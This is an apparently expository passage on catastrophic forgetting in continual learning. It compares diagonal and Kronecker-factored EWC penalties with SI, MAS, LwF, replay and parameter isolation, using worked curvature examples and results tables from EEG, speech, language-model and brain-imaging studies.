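Consider a unit with one output and two inputs that nearly always rise and fall together. If each input has an average square of 1 and their average product is 0.9, a squared-error loss has this curvature for the two weights:

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

Moving the weights by δ from their optimum raises the old task's loss by ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of that loss. If H has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off the diagonal for two weights, raising both by 1 increases the loss by ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9, because the two changes push the output in the same direction. Raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 increases it by only ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1, because the changes almost cancel. A diagonal penalty omits the 0.9 and gives 1.0 for both moves.

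Suppose a new task favours one of these moves, and its loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The table shows how far the weights move with λ = 1.

| Move the new task favours | True cost to the old task | Diagonal penalty | Distance covered, full curvature | Distance covered, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 34% | 50% |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 91% | 50% |

The diagonal penalty allows too much of the harmful move and blocks half of a nearly harmless one. Changing λ cannot correct both errors. At λ = 1.9 the penalty on the harmful move is correct, but the penalty on the nearly harmless one is 19 times too large.

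Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, kept the interactions between weights in the same layer and ignored those between layers. Even one layer's full curvature matrix is too large to store. A layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs has 78,400 weights, so the matrix has more than 6 billion entries. They replaced it with two much smaller matrices, an approach known as Kronecker factoring. Q holds the average product of each pair of the layer's inputs, and G holds the average curvature of the loss for each pair of its outputs. If D_ki is the change in the weight from input i to output k, the penalty is

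½ Σ G_kl Q_ij D_ki D_lj, summing over all pairs of weights

In the two-weight example, G is 1 and Q equals H, so the formula gives the correct 1.9 and 0.1. For the larger layer, Q and G together hold about 625,000 numbers, eight times the number of weights. A layer with as many inputs as outputs needs only twice the number of weights. The storage can also grow with the number of tasks, because the sum of two such products is not generally a product of the same form.

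Ritter and colleagues tested the idea with the task label on a sequence of five datasets, each with ten classes and its own head. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on the last dataset. Both EWC rows use a separate penalty for each old task, so they differ only in the curvature.

| Method | Digits | Letters | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
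| SI | 87.3 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 77.2 |
| EWC, diagonal | 97.8 | 94.7 | 89.1 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 83.0 |
| EWC, Kronecker-factored | 97.9 | 94.9 | 89.3 | 85.8 | 58.8 | 85.3 |

The extra matrices raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points on each of the first three datasets and by 5 to 6 points on each of the last two. Diagonal EWC retained the early tasks well but had trouble learning CIFAR-10, so its main problem here was that it blocked harmless changes, as in the second row of the two-weight example. SI learned CIFAR-10 almost as well as the Kronecker-factored version but forgot much more of the early datasets.

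Another remedy changes the coordinates. If we describe the two weights by their sum and difference, suitably scaled, the curvatures are 1.9 and 0.1 with no interaction, and a diagonal penalty is exact. *Rotate your Networks* (Liu, Masana and colleagues, 2018) applies such a rotation to each layer, replacing its weight matrix with a fixed rotation of the inputs, a new trainable matrix and a fixed rotation of the outputs. Together the three compute the same function as the original matrix, but EWC now scores the rotated weights. The rotations take up as much space as Q and G.

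In one layer of a small digit classifier, the rotation raised the diagonal's share of the Fisher information matrix's energy (the sum of its squared entries) from 40.8 to 74.4 per cent. On MNIST split into two tasks of five digits, rotated EWC beat ordinary EWC at every λ that Liu and colleagues tried. However, their network had one output layer and no task label, so their accuracies do not show how much the rotation helps when the label is available.

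### Far from the anchor

Even a complete curvature matrix describes the old loss only near the anchor. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class of an old image a probability of 0.99. The gap between its two logits is about 4.6, and the exact Fisher information for that gap is 0.0099. If later training closes the gap, each class has a probability of 0.5 and the loss on the image rises by 0.68, but the quadratic approximation predicts a rise of 0.10. If training reverses the gap, so that the wrong class has a probability of 0.99, the loss rises by 4.6 and the quadratic predicts 0.42.

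The quadratic penalty is also wrong in the other direction. Doubling the gap raises the probability of the correct class to 0.9999, which does the old task no harm, but the penalty is 0.10, the same as for closing the gap.

Huszár expected the Laplace approximation to make penalties too strong when data are limited. Ritter and colleagues found the opposite on 50 permuted MNIST tasks. In their version of the penalty, λ should in theory be 1, but 3 worked best, and they conclude that the approximation underestimates how tightly the old tasks constrain the weights. One possible reason is that the loss rises steeply far from the anchor.

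They also tested Schwarz and colleagues' worry that the old tasks' Fisher information no longer applies once the anchor moves. Using the old data, which continual learning normally forbids, they recomputed every task's curvature at the latest parameters. Accuracy on the 50 tasks did not change significantly. On the five datasets, the recomputed diagonal version averaged 82.6 per cent, against 83.0 for diagonal EWC. So reusing old curvature did little harm in these tests. The recomputed penalty is still a quadratic, though, and can be wrong far from its anchor. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' noise experiment is more direct evidence of that problem, since adding noise to weights that the Fisher information rated as irrelevant lowered an agent's Atari score.

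A practical remedy is to keep the network near its anchor by using a low learning rate. De Lange and colleagues found that the penalty methods forgot less at low rates on the eight-dataset sequence from flowers to house numbers, but a low rate can also make a very different new task harder to learn.

### Long sequences

Errors in the diagonal penalty add up as tasks accumulate. Suppose ten tasks in a row have the curvature H from the two-weight example, each with a different optimum. A fair compromise moves the weights a tenth of the way towards the tenth task's optimum in every direction. After nine tasks, the summed diagonal penalty has a curvature of 9 in both directions. The weights then move 1.9/(1.9 + 9), or 17 per cent, of the way along (1, 1), so the network forgets too much in that direction. Along (1, −1) they move only 0.1/(0.1 + 9), or 1 per cent, of the way and are almost frozen.

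For a linear model with a squared-error loss, a penalty that keeps the full curvature matrix reproduces joint training exactly, however many tasks there are. The old losses add up to a single quadratic, which one anchor point and one summed matrix describe. A deep network's loss is not quadratic, so even the full matrix gives only an approximation.

Ritter and colleagues made their 50-task test deliberately hard by using a network with two hidden layers of only 100 units, about 90,000 parameters. The tasks shared one output layer and the same ten digit classes, which makes the test domain-incremental. The Kronecker-factored penalty kept average accuracy above 90 per cent and almost matched a network trained on all the tasks at once. The diagonal versions and SI scored clearly lower, even though Ritter and colleagues tuned the penalty strength and optimiser separately for each method, using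 held-out images from every task.

The balance between the first and latest tasks also depended on the penalty strength, λ. At λ = 1, the network learned the latest task well but forgot much of the first with either penalty, though more slowly with the Kronecker-factored one. At λ = 100, it retained the first task but could not learn new ones properly. At λ = 3, the network performed about equally well on both tasks with the Kronecker-factored penalty, but no λ achieved a comparable balance with the diagonal penalty. The network therefore had enough capacity for nearly all 50 tasks, but the diagonal penalty could not use it.

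SI and MAS forgot little across the 50 Omniglot alphabets because the alphabets can share features. In permuted MNIST, by contrast, each shuffling of the pixels needs its own first-layer weights. The number of tasks seems to matter less than how much they compete for the same parameters.

### Brain recordings from different people

Tasks can compete because they come from different people. Peire and colleagues tested EWC, SI and MAS on recognising emotions from electroencephalograms (EEG), which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Each person was one task. The test was domain-incremental because the emotion classes stayed the same and the network received no information about who each recording came from.

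Peire and colleagues used two public datasets. In DREAMER, 23 people watched film clips while wearing a low-cost headset with 14 channels, and the task was to classify their emotions into four classes. In SEED, 15 people watched clips in three sessions each while a laboratory system recorded 62 channels, and the task had three classes. They trained a small convolutional network on about four fifths of the people, one after another, and held out the rest. They chose λ for each method in preliminary runs and averaged the results over several random seeds.

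| Dataset | Method | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | F1 score on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMER | Fine-tuning | 29.7 | 51.9 | 0.22 |
| DREAMER | EWC | 34.9 | 24.4 | 0.25 |
| DREAMER | SI | 33.7 | 30.8 | 0.23 |
| DREAMER | MAS | 33.2 | 39.7 | 0.23 |
| SEED | Fine-tuning | 52.4 | 29.9 | 0.46 |
| SEED | EWC | 52.2 | 14.3 | 0.44 |
| SEED | SI | 50.9 | 19.3 | 0.43 |
| SEED | MAS | 50.1 | 20.9 | 0.42 |

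EWC halved forgetting on both datasets, but final accuracy rose by only 5 points on DREAMER and did not rise at all on SEED, because much of the reduction in forgetting came from learning less in the first place. Adding the forgetting back to the final accuracy gives the networks' accuracy on each person just after they had learned that person's recordings. This was about 80 per cent with fine-tuning, but roughly 58 per cent on DREAMER and 65 per cent on SEED with EWC.

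Peire and colleagues trace this to conflicting gradients. The update that helped with one person often pointed away from the update for the next, even among the parameters with the highest EWC importance for both people. If two people need different values of the same parameter, a penalty can only produce a compromise between them.

They also found that SI's importances grew roughly linearly with the number of people while the parameter changes shrank, and they call the methods inherently unscalable. That claim seems too strong for their own version of EWC, since its decay factor of 0.9 caps the total importance at ten times that of one task.

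The order in which the network was trained on different people mattered a great deal. When Peire and colleagues shuffled this order five times and tested on the same unseen person from SEED, EWC's F1 score ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. But fine-tuning without any penalty ranged from 0.40 to 0.59, so much of this variation comes from the recordings. None of EWC, SI and MAS reliably improved performance on new people, which was Peire and colleagues' main goal, but these methods are designed to preserve performance on old tasks. Without a joint-training result, it is also unclear how well any single network of this size could have done on everyone.

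### Nine Indian languages

T and Nirmala trained a Hindi speech recognition model on eight more languages, a test that combines dissimilar tasks with little data. A third of the training recordings were noisy, and the test set had 200 clean and 200 noisy recordings per language. T and Nirmala treat each language as a task but do not state whether the model receives the language at test time. If it does not, the test goes beyond domain-incremental learning, because most of these languages have their own script and the model must also choose the right one.

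With one of its two decoders, the model forgot even more under EWC than under fine-tuning. T and Nirmala tried only two values of the penalty strength λ, 5 and 10, and forgetting stayed close to that of fine-tuning at both. Since the best λ for EWC on image tasks has ranged from tens to hundreds of thousands, their result may reflect these two settings more than EWC itself. They conclude more broadly that consolidating weights suits recurrent decoders and sequences of languages less well.

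With LwF, the model was sensitive to the penalty's weight, which sets the balance between old and new languages. At a weight of 0.5, it hardly learned the new languages and got nearly every word wrong. At 0.1, it made about as many errors as fine-tuning, or fewer, and forgot much less. Training for more passes lowered the error on each new language but increased forgetting under every method. T and Nirmala tested only one order of languages. They report that even the best error rates were often too high for practical use.

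### One hundred sets of facts in a language model

Zhang and colleagues ran the longest of these tests, in which Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, learned 100 sets of questions and answers. They used three collections: random strings of symbols, facts about fictional things, and real questions that the model had failed to answer beforehand. The test is domain-incremental, since the model receives no task label and the form of the task never changes. It measures only memorising, because it reuses the training questions.

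Each cell gives the percentage of all answers the model still got right after the last task, then the percentage it got right on each task just after learning it. SI and online EWC protected only the small LoRA matrices. "Distillation" is a form of LwF, "replay" uses text that the previous version of the model generates, and "merging" folds the LoRA matrices into the main weights after each task.

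| Method | Random symbols | Fictional facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 / 97.4 | 1.4 / 96.0 | 1.3 / 97.9 |
| SI | 1.3 / 96.4 | 1.8 / 95.3 | 4.7 / 99.3 |
| Online EWC | 1.0 / 86.0 | 4.5 / 89.2 | 4.5 / 99.0 |
| Distillation | 3.3 / 99.8 | 2.8 / 99.7 | 6.6 / 100.0 |
| Replay | 4.2 / 99.8 | 7.5 / 99.4 | 12.5 / 100.0 |
| Distillation, replay and merging | 23.2 / 99.5 | 33.0 / 99.4 | 39.0 / 99.5 |
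| The same with SI | 18.5 / 99.3 | 41.8 / 99.3 | 44.3 / 99.5 |

A model that remembered only the last of the 100 tasks would score 1 per cent, which is about what SI and online EWC achieved on the random symbols. With SI alone, the model still learned nearly every new answer. Online EWC made the model less able to learn new answers on the first two collections without protecting much old knowledge. On the fictional facts, it reduced new learning by 7 points and preserved 3 points of old knowledge, so a larger λ would probably not have helped. A stronger penalty might have helped SI more, because the search tried only one strength each for SI and EWC but several settings for distillation and replay.

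LoRA makes interactions between parameters unusually strong. It represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two small matrices, BA. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged. A diagonal penalty still penalises this move because every parameter has moved from its anchor. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies Kronecker-factored penalties to LoRA fine-tuning, but these factors cover interactions within each matrix, not those between A and B.

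SI is more useful in combination with other mechanisms than alone. Adding it to distillation, replay and merging raised final retention by about 9 points on the fictional facts and 5 on the real questions, but lowered it by about 5 on the random symbols. Variation between seeds could account for several points of each change. The full combination averaged 34.9 per cent across the three collections, compared with 1.2 per cent for fine-tuning.

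Accuracy on earlier tasks still declined. Zhang and colleagues define a half-life as the number of later tasks after which accuracy on a task falls below half its starting value. Fine-tuning had a half-life of one or two tasks, while the full combination had a half-life of 19 tasks on the symbols and 32 on the other two collections.

### Brain scans and large image models

*A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to reconstruct three-dimensional brain scans. After pretraining, the model learned four further groups of scans in turn: healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and brain tumours. This test is also domain-incremental, because the task stayed the same while the people scanned changed.

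They compared EWC with sequential training and their own method, Graph-Blueprint Pruning, which finds the modules that matter most to each group of scans and stops later training from changing them. The table shows two measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio compares brightness point by point, and a loss of 10 decibels means the squared error has grown tenfold. Structural similarity compares local patterns and equals 1 for a perfect copy. One version of the model took a single scan as input and the other took two.

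| Method | Forgetting, one scan (decibels) | Forgetting, two scans (decibels) | Final structural similarity, one scan | Final structural similarity, two scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 5.93 | 3.00 | 0.829 | 0.802 |
| EWC | 10.20 | 12.13 | 0.835 | 0.782 |
| Graph-Blueprint Pruning | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.810 | 0.688 |

EWC led to more forgetting than training with no protection, as measured by brightness. Most of the forgetting came after the tumour scans, in which swelling and lesions distort the whole brain. In the single-scan version, EWC's signal-to-noise ratio on the three earlier groups fell to between 8 and 13 decibels, compared with 19 to 26 for Graph-Blueprint Pruning.

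However, EWC was slightly ahead on structural similarity with one scan. The training loss was itself based on structural similarity, and Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that this let EWC and sequential training fit that measure more freely. The choice of loss may also explain EWC's forgetting. Fisher information computed from a structural loss would give little protection to parameters that set the overall brightness, so EWC may have roughly preserved structure but not brightness, which the evaluation also measured.

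Large image models often learn from unlabelled pictures, for instance by matching two altered copies of the same image. *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026) surveys continual learning in this setting. When such training continues at scale on paired images and text, EWC and SI are commonly used as baselines and do worse than the alternatives. Where penalties improve retention, the model learns new material less well.

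The penalties work better at a smaller scale. The survey reports that SI worked particularly well with two of these unlabelled training methods, and that MAS narrowed the gap to joint training with two others. Unlabelled training also seems to cause less forgetting than labelled training to begin with. Masip and colleagues attribute this partly to flatter minima, where the network tolerates larger changes to its parameters. Flatter minima also suit a quadratic penalty, because its approximation of the loss holds over a wider region.

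### What the alternatives cost

Replay does not depend on importance scores, but it needs either old data or a model that can imitate them. Peire and colleagues note that storing brain recordings raises privacy concerns and can take large memory buffers. Replay also slowed training several-fold in De Lange and colleagues' timings. Unlabelled training needs many more passes through the data, so the network may overfit the few stored images.

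Generated replay avoids storing old data. In the language-model test by Zhang and colleagues, the previous version of the model wrote 300 sequences before each new task, and these were discarded after training. Generating the sequences takes extra computation and makes the results less predictable. With a lower sampling temperature, which makes the text less varied, average retention hardly changed, but the spread between seeds rose from 2.1 to 7.9 points. A model that can reproduce its old data may also reveal it, so generated replay does not necessarily satisfy a rule against keeping records.

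Parameter isolation protects old tasks more firmly but uses up capacity or storage. PackNet ran out of free weights on De Lange and colleagues' longest sequence. Graph-Blueprint Pruning almost eliminated forgetting in the brain scans, but structural similarity with two scans fell from 0.802 to 0.688. O-LoRA, which Zhang and colleagues tested, keeps a separate pair of LoRA matrices for each task, so after 100 tasks it stores 100 pairs. It retained about as many answers as merging did. On the two natural-language collections, it also kept more of the model's general ability, averaging 27 to 29 per cent on tests of mathematics and knowledge, compared with 13 per cent for merging and 69 per cent for the original model.

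A penalty on parameters makes most sense when the old data must be discarded, the network cannot grow, and the tasks are few or similar enough to share most of their parameters. LwF also works under the first two conditions, and often works better than the penalties, but it did worse than all three on De Lange and colleagues' eight unrelated datasets. If the layers are small enough, a Kronecker-factored penalty is worth its extra storage. If the model can generate its own replay, SI can still be a useful addition if a trial on similar tasks shows that it helps. It stores two numbers per trainable parameter.
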